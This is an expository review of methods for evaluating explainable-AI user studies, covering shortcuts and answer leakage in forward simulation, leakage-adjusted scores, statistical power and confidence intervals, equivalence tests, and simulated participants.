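Participants who understand an explanation and make an effort may still not need it to answer a study's questions. If they can reach the right answers another way, called a shortcut, the group without explanations also scores well and the study finds little or no benefit. The opposite problem is leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer without conveying how the model works. Leakage raises scores only for participants who see the explanation, so the study can find a benefit that isn't real.

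### Answering from the true label

Forward simulation has an obvious shortcut, which is to predict the true label. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of animal photographs correctly and participants can recognise the animals themselves. Participants who always predict the true label will match the classifier 90% of the time without knowing anything about it, so an explanation can improve their accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

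Researchers can prevent this by showing more of the model's errors. If half the cases are errors, as in the two animal tasks that Colin and colleagues used, participants who always predict the true label will be right only 50% of the time. Suppose an explanation lets people anticipate 30% of the errors and doesn't change their other predictions. It will raise accuracy by three points if 10% of the cases are errors, which a small study could easily miss, and by 15 points if half are.

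The 15-point gain doesn't show how much the explanation would help in normal use, where errors are rarer. To estimate that, researchers have to weight the results for correct and incorrect outputs by how often each occurs in practice, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Participants also need to know that the model will often be wrong. Otherwise they may keep predicting that it will be right, as people apparently did in the food experiment.

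Researchers can also block the shortcut by using material whose true label people don't know. Kim and colleagues removed the class names from their images, and Baer and colleagues invented an AI that classified curves. Both choices make the task less like real use.

A study can also miss an explanation's benefit when participants classify the images themselves and already do well without help. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes two experiments with a method that reduces a network's decision to a few visual features. In the first, non-experts sorted breast cancer cells into four categories. The researchers expected this to be hard, but after brief practice participants did almost as well as the network, and the explanations brought no improvement. In the second, participants had to distinguish five similar kinds of seagull, and the explanations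 raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. A pilot without explanations would have shown how little room for improvement the first task left.

The researchers suggest asking people to predict the outputs of several networks that differ in accuracy. A person's ability to recognise seagulls doesn't change between networks, so it can't explain why they can predict the outputs of both an accurate network and an inaccurate one.

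### Judging a model by its labels

People who judge a whole model can take the same shortcut. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people decided whether a classifier was good enough to sell. They came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predicted breed and a saliency map from one of three methods. They then rated the classifier from 1 (definitely not ready for customers) to 5 (definitely ready) and gave a reason.

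Participants rated a working classifier and four faulty set-ups. In three of the faulty set-ups, participants could see the problem from the labels alone. The researchers had trained one classifier on random labels, reset the last layer of another, and tested a third on dog breeds it had never learned. Participants rejected all three, mainly because the labels were wrong. The median rating for the classifier trained on random labels was 1 or 2, depending on the type of map. Anyone who recognises a pug can reject the label "Saint Bernard" without a map, so these set-ups could hardly have shown a benefit from the maps.

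The fourth faulty classifier had learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its labels were presumably mostly right, and people needed the maps to find the fault. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the classifier. With two of the three types of map, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound classifier. With the third type, Integrated Gradients, both classifiers had a median rating of 3.

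Müller counts the lower ratings as a benefit of the maps, but nobody rated a classifier without maps, so the experiment can't show what the maps added. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may have relied on the labels because they knew the dog breeds, and might behave differently with an unfamiliar subject.

A later experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), included the missing comparison group. In it, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on a similar scale. The faulty classifiers had learned to link one breed with an artificial signal in the image. When the researchers added that signal to a photograph of another breed, a faulty classifier switched its prediction to the linked breed more than 85% of the time.

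One group saw only the predictions. Others also saw a SmoothGrad saliency map, TCAV scores for how strongly named concepts affected the output, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned some participants that a classifier might rely on such signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
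|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw only the predictions gave the faulty classifier a 4 even after the warning. Judging by the labels had worked well for three of the faults in the earlier experiment, but here it misled them.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the faulty classifier. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected it. Clear rejection is a strict standard. Unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a median rating one point lower than people who saw only predictions did, and they rated the sound classifier no lower. That looks like a modest benefit, although medians on a five-point scale are a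 coarse measure. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general rather than helping them detect the fault.

### How explanations give away the answer

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, people predict a model's output for a case after seeing an explanation of that same case. But many explanations contain the output or strongly hint at it. An "explanation" that just named the predicted class would let people get every answer right without learning anything about how the model works. Such an explanation outscored every real method in one part of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which used language models in place of people.

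Leakage can also be hidden. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the example of an explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. It looks like an ordinary highlight, but anyone who spots the pattern can read off the output.

Honest explanations also leak the model's output. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) studies models that judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. An explanation of the form "A is a B" usually accompanies a judgment that the statement follows, and "A is not a B" usually accompanies a judgment of contradiction, so the wording alone can reveal the output. Leakage makes forward simulation a bad test of an explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation bad, since people can hardly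 justify an answer without hinting at it. Decision tasks avoid this problem because they already show participants the output.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) uses "leaky" in an unrelated sense, for explanations that hide details people need in order to interpret them correctly.

### Two tests that limit leakage

Researchers can prevent leakage by removing the explanations before the test or by asking about an altered input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did both. They used one model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The models were right 81% and 83% of the time. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

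- **LIME**, which the fraud studies also tested, listed five features, such as words, and their estimated effects on the model's score.
- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar example from a stored set, along with the features that mattered most to the match.
- **Decision Boundary** changed the input step by step until the output flipped.
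- **Composite** combined the other four.

In the forward test, people first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Nobody saw explanations for the new inputs. An explanation that only named the output would not have helped, because people already had the outputs for the examples.

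In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and then predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. The explanation stayed on the screen while they predicted, but it could only give away the original output, which they had already seen.

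The model had classified one review in the counterfactual test, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", the two words that LIME had marked as positive, and the output stayed positive. Among people who got LIME or Prototype explanations, three of six predicted this before seeing the explanations and five of six afterwards.

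The explanations were less useful for a review that described a film as "bittersweet". Under Anchor's rule, the output would stay positive if the review contained that word, but the altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule didn't apply. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of the 13 people who had an explanation predicted this.

Both tests also blocked the simplest shortcuts by balancing the cases. Each class had equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, and in the counterfactual test the output changed half the time. A screening test checked that people understood this. More recent work still uses counterfactual tests, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does to compare two kinds of explanation for language models.

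### Two significant results out of twenty

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part again with a different model and kind of explanation. After exclusions, the study had 39 sessions and 2,166 responses. Without explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the models' outputs for the film reviews and 71% for the census data.

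The table shows the change in accuracy after people saw explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The first two result columns and the last two group the same responses differently. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8)* | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
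| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) | −2.6 (±9.6) | +9.5 (±8.6)* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Only LIME on the census data (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) produced a significant change. Even if no explanation had an effect, about one in 20 comparisons would be significant by chance. A strict correction for 20 comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, and neither result meets it.

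The other 18 results are mostly inconclusive. For instance, LIME's result on the film reviews is compatible with a gain of more than ten points. Hase and Bansal say that some of the methods may help in ways they could not measure precisely. The study is therefore better evidence about how to design a test than about which explanations work.

People also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for the output. LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for both kinds of data, although Composite produced no significant gain. In the counterfactual test, people's ratings of an explanation did not reliably predict whether they then answered correctly.

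### Seeing the same cases twice

In both tests, the same people predicted the same outputs, first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement must therefore come from the explanations.

But other things besides the explanations also changed between the two rounds. By the second round of both tests, people had already thought about each question once, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples a second time. Practice could raise the second score, while tiredness or a tendency to repeat the first answer could lower it.

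Suppose an explanation raises scores by four points and practice raises them by another four. The explanation will appear to add eight. If tiredness lowers scores by four points instead, the explanation will appear to have no benefit. Researchers can separate these effects by having another group do both rounds without explanations, but this experiment had no such group. Reversing the order for half the participants is a weaker solution, because people who have learned something from an explanation can't forget it for the round without one.

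Another risk is regression to the mean: people who score unusually badly in the first round, partly through bad luck, tend to do better in the second whatever they see in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the average or only about a point below it, so bad luck in the first round probably does not explain those gains.

### What removing the explanation costs

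Pruthi and colleagues argue that people should not have explanations during the test, because even a genuine explanation can encode the model's output. Their own method applies this rule to trained models that stand in for people. The rule prevents leakage, but it also changes what the study measures. People have to work out a general pattern from a few examples, remember it and apply it to new cases, whereas a doctor or fraud analyst would normally have an explanation for the case in front of them.

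In the forward test, people could not look back at the 16 examples, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. A null result could come from poor memory rather than an unhelpful explanation. Consistent with this, accuracy with Prototype explanations rose by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanation was on the screen, but fell by 2.6 points in the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest these explanations may help only when people see them next to the input, though wide confidence intervals make this uncertain. Letting people look back at the examples, as Colin and colleagues did, reduces the load on memory.

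Researchers can keep the explanation on the screen if they alter the inputs, but the alterations can be unnatural. A program that swapped words in the film reviews produced phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". People who understand how a model treats ordinary reviews may be unable to predict how it will treat such phrases. Hase and Bansal defend these inputs by arguing that the model will produce some output for them, and that they wanted to test its behaviour in general.

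Sia and colleagues use the explanation to decide how to alter the input. In their example, the statement is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", so they replace "dog" with "animal" and check whether the model's answer for the new statement agrees with the logic of the explanation. If it doesn't, the explanation misdescribes the model. This method avoids leakage because nobody has to guess an output from the explanation, but it tests only whether the explanation is faithful and can't show whether it helps people.

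### Adjusting the score for leakage

Another option is to keep the explanation and correct for leakage afterwards. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a score for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They calculated it using a trained language model in place of human participants, but the method also works with people.

The score requires three predictions of the model's output for each case: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct. For each case, the change in accuracy is:

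change = correct with input and explanation (1 or 0) − correct with input alone (1 or 0)

Researchers average these changes separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then give the two groups equal weight:

leakage-adjusted simulatability = (average change for leaking explanations + average change for non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 do not leak it and lower accuracy by 5 points. The overall gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points. The adjusted score is lower, at (20 − 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points, because it weights the two groups equally instead of by size.

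The adjustment can reverse how explanations rank. On a set of common-sense questions, the language model predicted 92.3% of another model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the people's scored 14.7.

### Why equal weighting does not remove leakage

Sia and colleagues, citing Pruthi and colleagues, object that averaging the two groups may not solve the problem when leakage is common. In the leaking group, the score still compares predictions made with a leaking explanation to predictions made without any explanation. The 20-point gain in the example above therefore includes everything the leak contributed, and averaging only limits that gain to half of the score.

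Useless explanations can therefore get a good score. Suppose people predict 70% of outputs correctly from the input alone, and the explanations only name the output. A few are garbled, so they don't reveal the output or change accuracy. The readable ones leak the output and raise accuracy to 100%, a gain of 30 points. The adjusted score is 15 points, twice as high as in the first example.

Sia and colleagues found something similar. Their system normally wrote explanations from a statement, the picture it referred to and the predicted label, but they also had it write explanations from only one of the three. Explanations written from the label alone cannot contain anything about the particular case, yet they got an adjusted score of 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for explanations written from all three. Explanations written from only the statement or only the picture scored below zero. The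 gap between the label-only and full explanations is small and may be due to chance, but if the score had controlled for leakage, the label-only explanations should have scored well below the full ones.

Equal weighting is also unstable when nearly all the explanations leak. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of people's explanations leaked the answer for the common-sense questions, and 97% did for a task like the one with the barking dog. At 97%, a study with 100 cases would have only three non-leaking explanations, and changing one prediction among those three would move the adjusted score by almost 17 points. The researchers' datasets were much larger, but few user studies could include enough cases to avoid this problem.

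The score also depends on whether a person or a language model judges which explanations leak the answer. Three of the researchers took the language model's role for 600 cases, which required 1,800 responses. The language model had classified 214 of the explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could identify the output from the explanation alone in 87 of these, or 41%.

Asking people to rate explanations has the same problem. When online workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, their ratings were more closely related to whether the explanation leaked the answer than to whether the explanation and input together led to a correct prediction. Explanations that leaked the answer averaged 2.58 for the common-sense questions and 3.21 for the other task, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for those that did not.

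## Sample size and what a non-significant result can rule out

Even a study with a suitable task, the right comparison group and no leakage can miss a real benefit if it collects too little data. How much data it needs depends on the size of the benefit and on how much people's scores vary. Researchers can calculate this before they start, and readers can often estimate it from the published figures.

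### The smallest effect a study can detect

If two groups take the same test, one with explanations and one without, their average scores will differ a little even if the explanations do nothing, because one group will happen to contain more skilled or luckier people. A study can reliably detect a benefit only if the benefit is large enough to distinguish from this chance variation.

Researchers therefore often divide a difference by the standard deviation between participants, as Haag did, and call the result Cohen's d. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, about what Nguyen and colleagues found, a five-point benefit gives a d of 0.5. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five.

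With n people in each of two groups, the typical chance error in the difference (the standard error) is √(2 ÷ n), in units of d. To be significant at the 0.05 level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Adding the two numbers gives:

smallest detectable d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

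| People per group | Smallest detectable d | In points of accuracy, if the standard deviation is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.02 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| 63 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 390 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1,940 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. The last row uses the average benefit that Haag's meta-analysis found for adding explanations to AI recommendations. If that is the true effect, a study with 30 people per group will get a significant result about 6% of the time, barely more often than if the explanations did nothing.

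### Two published null results

Colin and colleagues found no significant benefit from saliency maps when people had to predict how a classifier would label two kinds of fox. They write that 30 people per condition guaranteed "sufficient statistical power", but their appendix on the experiments contains no power calculation. Each person answered 21 test questions, or 630 per group, and people without explanations got about 60% right. If everyone were equally skilled, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect a difference of about eight percentage points.

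That is the best case, because comparing every pair of the experiment's eight groups makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The correction Colin and colleagues used for pairwise comparisons in their other two tasks sets a stricter threshold, which raises the detectable difference to about 11 points.

The second fraud study, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, had 500 payments in each condition, and the analysts judged about 82% of them correctly. If the payments were independent, the study could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about seven percentage points. Only about 75 payments per condition were fraudulent, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect in the share of frauds caught was about 23 points.

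### Why one person's answers are not independent

These calculations count every answer as a separate piece of evidence, although one person's answers tend to resemble each other, as in the food experiment. A standard correction is:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If participants in the fox task differed in true accuracy with a standard deviation of ten points, ρ would be about 0.04, and the 630 answers would be worth about 350 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference would rise from eight points to almost 11, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

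Ignoring the correlation between one person's ratings can also make a chance difference look significant. In the policing study, Mehrotra and colleagues asked 180 lay participants to rate the explanations' usefulness in each of eight rounds. They report that the ratings differed significantly between the four displays (F(3, 1436) = 4.35). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and 1,436 is the 1,440 ratings minus the four displays, so the analysis treated every rating as independent. If two ratings by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the corrected F would be about 2.6, just below the threshold for significance. People who like a display in one round will probably like it in the next, so the true correlation may well be higher.

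The fraud study had only three analysts, too few to put different people in different conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead randomly assigned the payments to conditions, and the same analysts worked through all the conditions. Random assignment makes the payments comparable, so 500 of them can give a fairly precise picture of how these three people decide, but almost no information about how much other analysts would differ from them.

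Amarasinghe and colleagues also ran a regression on decision times that adjusted for which analyst made each decision, and its results matched the simpler comparison. The adjustment accounts for one analyst being slower throughout, but it cannot show how a fourth analyst would react to the explanations. They point out that the three were the only analysts available for this job. That may be enough for the retailer, but a claim about fraud analysts in general would require more analysts.

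Researchers who want to generalise beyond the people they tested should normally model participants as a random effect, which means treating them as a sample from a larger population and estimating how much that population varies. The same applies to test items. If everyone judges the same 20 images, recruiting more people does not reduce the risk that those images happened to suit the explanation.

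Xuan and colleagues tested in a 2026 experiment whether people understood what they could and could not learn from an explanation. Their statistical model allowed some of the 316 participants to be better than others overall and some questions to be harder than others. It did not allow the benefit being tested to vary by question, which would matter for a claim about questions outside the experiment.

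### Where sample sizes come from

Most researchers in this field have not justified their sample sizes. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 and found no justification for the sample size in 88.2% of them. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis, although only 5% of all 220 studies were presented as preliminary or exploratory.

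Their standard was lenient, since following the sample sizes of earlier studies counted as a justification. A sample that was large enough for an earlier study can be far too small for a new one. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) describes a toolkit for running user studies and a trial of it with about 30 people in each condition, who made 20 decisions each. On a credit dataset, people were right 75.8% of the time with SHAP explanations and 62.4% with the model's prediction alone. On another dataset, the figures were 57.0% and 54.5%. If the answers are treated as independent, a study would need about nine people per condition to detect the first difference and about 310 to detect the second.

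Recent studies report power analyses more often, but many use a conventional value for the most important input, the expected effect size. For comparisons of several groups, researchers often use Cohen's f, which measures how far apart the groups' averages are relative to the variation within groups. An f of 0.25 is conventionally called a "medium" effect. With two groups of equal size, it corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.5, meaning the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

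Mehrotra and colleagues entered "the default effect size of 0.25" into G*Power, a free sample-size calculator, and got a target of about 179 people. Xuan and colleagues entered the same value and got 53 people per condition. Neither group explains why a medium effect would be the smallest one worth finding. With 45 people per display, the policing study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.59 standard deviations or more between two displays, over six times Haag's average. Its null result on whether people trusted the AI appropriately therefore does little to rule out small benefits.

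The convention caused no problem in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues because the effect was large. For one type of explanation, a chatbot that corrected misreadings raised people's accuracy from 49.3% to 76.0%. If the effect had not been significant, readers would have had to work out which effect sizes the sample could rule out.

The label "medium" can refer to effects of different sizes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) uses it for a d of 0.25 in some analyses and an f of 0.25 in others. In a comparison of two equal groups, the second effect is twice as large as the first, so detecting the first would require about 250 people per group and detecting the second about 63. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) give the significance level and power behind their target of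 190 participants, but not the effect size, which is also needed to calculate a sample size.

A more useful approach is to start from the study's purpose. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether automated scores could replace people's ratings. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it had 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.50 or more. The researchers argue that this was enough because a replacement score would have to match people's ratings closely, and a correlation below 0.30 would be of little use. The study could easily miss a correlation between 0.30 and 0.50 that was of some practical interest, but readers can see this gap and judge it for themselves.

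Researchers can also run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates the detectable effect for the sample they ended up with. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) reports one for its 149 participants. Unlike a sensitivity analysis, a power calculation based on the observed effect only restates the p-value.

### What a confidence interval rules out

Power describes what a study was likely to find. After the data are collected, the confidence interval is more informative because it also uses the observed result. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

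People with GradCAM maps averaged about 54% on the foxes, and people without explanations averaged about 60%. If people's skill varied as assumed above, the interval for this difference runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of one. That is good evidence against a useful benefit from GradCAM in this task, even though the experiment was too small to detect a five-point benefit reliably. People with plain gradient maps scored almost exactly the same as people without explanations, and the interval for that difference runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of seven, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

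The fraud study can be read in the same way if we assume the payments are independent. The analysts' accuracy was one percentage point higher with LIME than with the score alone, and the interval runs from a loss of four points to a gain of six. With SHAP, the share of frauds they caught was 11 points lower, and the interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of five. The data make a large improvement in catching fraud unlikely, but they don't rule out a large decline.

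Readers can do such calculations only if papers report enough, and just 52.9% of the saliency-map studies that Müller reviewed reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) compared people's ability to predict an image classifier's output with and without counterfactual explanations, and the two numbers it gives for the non-significant result are enough (t = 1.14, d = 0.28). Dividing d by t gives the standard error, and the resulting 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.76, so the study could not rule out a large benefit.

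Published statistics also need checking. Mehrotra and colleagues report that display type accounted for 20% of the variation in usefulness ratings (partial eta squared = 0.2), but their F value implies about 0.9%. Newen and colleagues call a difference in mistrust statistically significant with p = 0.070, although they had set the threshold at 0.05.

Peters and Carman draw too strong a conclusion from a non-significant result. They found no significant correlation between how broadly researchers generalised and how many people they had tested (p = 0.061), and took this as a sign that many broad claims lacked support. But the confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.01 to 0.34, so a moderate correlation was still possible. When they left out 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed, the correlation became significant (p = 0.027).

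### Equivalence tests and Bayes factors

An equivalence test is a formal version of the reasoning that Baer and colleagues used to exclude a ten-point drop in accuracy. If five points is the smallest difference that would matter, researchers test whether the data rule out a benefit of five points or more and, separately, a loss that large. Both tests have to be significant.

Showing that an explanation has little or no effect takes many participants. Even if the true difference between groups is zero, researchers need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

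In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used equivalence tests in a follow-up to their chess experiment. The 189 participants learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security pensions and, as in the chess experiment, got an informative explanation, a placebo or none. Three of the paper's five hypotheses are that one group will not do significantly better than another. A small enough study would usually confirm such hypotheses whether or not they were true, so an ordinary significance test is not enough. For ratings of the assistant's explanatory power, the tests showed neither a significant difference (p = 0.09) nor equivalence (p = 0.42), so 63 people per group were too few to settle the question.

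A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of four in favour of "no difference" means the data are four times as probable if there is no difference as under the alternative. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can count as evidence for a null hypothesis, but the researcher has to specify which effect sizes the alternative predicts.

Newen and colleagues compared satisfaction with a visual explanation of a classifier's uncertainty to satisfaction with plain accuracy figures. The averages differed by 0.11 on a five-point scale (d = 0.165, p = 0.25). How strongly this result favours no difference depends on the effect size the alternative hypothesis predicts. In a rough calculation, the data favour no difference by a factor of 3.7 if the alternative predicts effects of around one standard deviation, 2.0 if it predicts around half a standard deviation, and only 1.1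 if it predicts around 0.2. The data are therefore evidence against a large difference but can hardly distinguish a small one from none.

### Deciding before seeing the data

An equivalence test means little if the researcher picks the threshold after seeing the interval, since some threshold will always be wide enough to contain it. Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, outcomes, exclusions and analysis before they collect data.

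The pension experiment shows why the choice of outcome matters. Shymanski and colleagues scored the same test answers in two ways. People given informative explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people given none (p = 0.04), but their average error in years was not significantly smaller (p = 0.07). The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so it treated all errors of four years or more alike. Both measures are reasonable, and Shymanski and colleagues report both. However, they write in their abstract that the informative explanations beat both other conditions in "objective measures", which is true only of the bonus. Choosing an outcome in advance prevents the results from influencing the choice.

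Preregistration does not make a study sensitive. Mehrotra and colleagues preregistered their design and analysis, so they are less likely to have selected their null result from many possible analyses, but they based their sample size on the program's default.

### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Small studies also mislead when they find a benefit. Suppose the true effect of an explanation is 0.2 standard deviations and many researchers test it with 30 people per group. About 12% of them will get a significant result. To be significant, the observed effect has to be at least 0.51, so these studies will all overstate the benefit at least two and a half times. The average estimate among those that find a significant benefit will be about 0.63. With 390 people per group, about 80% of the studies would get a significant result, and their average estimate would be about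 0.23.

In the study by Newen and colleagues, a comparison of the two groups could be significant only if the estimated effect size was above about 0.28. This largely explains why their effect sizes were, as they put it, "luckily" high enough wherever they found significance. Similarly, the benefit of 5.6 points (p = 0.045) in the cat-and-horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues is close to the smallest that could have been significant with 64 participants, so the true benefit may well be smaller.

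These inflated estimates can cause the next null result. A researcher who reads that an explanation has an effect of 0.63 will calculate that 40 people per group are enough. If the true effect is 0.2, the new study has only about a 15% chance of a significant result. Its result will probably seem to contradict the earlier one, even though both studies tested the same small benefit.

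## Replacing human participants with trained models and language models

Detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group, so comparing ten explanation methods with an AI-only group would take about 4,300 people. Few researchers can afford that, and most studies test only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often choose those methods for being well known and use their default settings. A null result then applies only to the methods the study tested.

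A program, called a simulator, can take the participant's place. Colin and colleagues scored explanations by how well they helped a meta-predictor predict a classifier's outputs, and their formula doesn't require the meta-predictor to be human. Simulators cost far less than user studies. Chen and colleagues paid 80 people $2.50 each, $200 in total, to compare four displays on one task. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 simulated experiments in *ConSim* for about $7.

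### Training a program to answer the study's questions

Chen and colleagues call their method SimEvals. It has three steps:

1. **Build the questions.** The researcher chooses a dataset, a model to explain and a rule that gives the correct answer to each question. A program then generates many questions, each containing the information that a participant would see, such as facts about a person and an explanation of the model's output.
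2. **Train the simulator.** A machine-learning model learns from questions with their correct answers, much as participants learn from practice questions with feedback. Nobody tells it how to use the explanation.
3. **Test the simulator.** The simulator answers new questions. The researcher repeats the process with a new simulator for each explanation, and one for no explanation, and compares their accuracies.

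High accuracy means the display contains information that predicts the right answer. Chen and colleagues intended the method to screen out unpromising explanations before researchers pay for a user study. They stress that it does not replace the study, and that a simulator's accuracy is not a forecast of people's accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. The first was forward simulation with census data, which Hase and Bansal had already tested on people. For the other two, Chen's team recruited its own online participants, 20 for each display. Each participant answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

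In the second task, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether a model would raise the price if the item were longer. The third task was to detect an error in a model's training data. In some datasets, the researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high-income people to the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. A model trained on such data can learn to treat being 38 as a sign of high income. Participants saw plots that combined the explanations for 1,000 people and had to say whether the model had a problem.

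The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the second and third tasks. The simulators in the furniture task had trained on 1,000 questions. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, and these contributions serve as the explanation.

| Shown to participants | Furniture, simulator | Furniture, people | Data error, simulator | Data error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
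| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| No explanation | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

In both tasks, the explanations that gave the simulator a large advantage also gave people one. LIME was significantly better than everything else in the furniture task, and SHAP and GAM were significantly better than the other two displays in the data-error task.

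The reversal between the tasks makes sense because LIME and SHAP scores for length mean different things. LIME approximates the model near one case with a straight-line formula, so the sign of its score shows whether a longer item would cost more. A positive SHAP score means that the item's actual length contributed to a high price, which could still fall if the item were longer. The simulations reflected this difference without anyone having to work it out beforehand.

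### How much the checks show

These two checks are good evidence that simulators can find large differences. They are weaker evidence that simulators can find small ones, because in each task the best explanations came close to containing the answer and the others did not. In the furniture task, the simulator even reversed the order of the two conditions below LIME, doing slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse with SHAP.

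That last difference was not significant, and 20 people per display is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for SHAP compared with no explanation runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of one, which is good evidence against a useful benefit. For GAM, it runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of six, so GAM could still have helped people even though the simulator showed almost no gain.

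The check on forward simulation is much weaker than the other two. Chen and colleagues' simulator scored 100% with LIME, 93.7% with Anchor rules and 88.7% without an explanation. The human scores they used for comparison were in the same order, at 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%. But a random order of three conditions would match one time in six, and the gap between LIME and Anchor in the human data could easily be due to chance.

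The simulator and the people also did different tasks. The simulator received an explanation of the same case whose output it had to predict. Adding up LIME's scores for a case roughly gives the model's output, so the explanation leaked the answer, which Hase and Bansal designed their tests to avoid. The human figures are the average accuracy before explanations plus each method's average gain, combined over the forward and counterfactual tests. The matching order therefore doesn't show that the simulator and the people used LIME in the same way.

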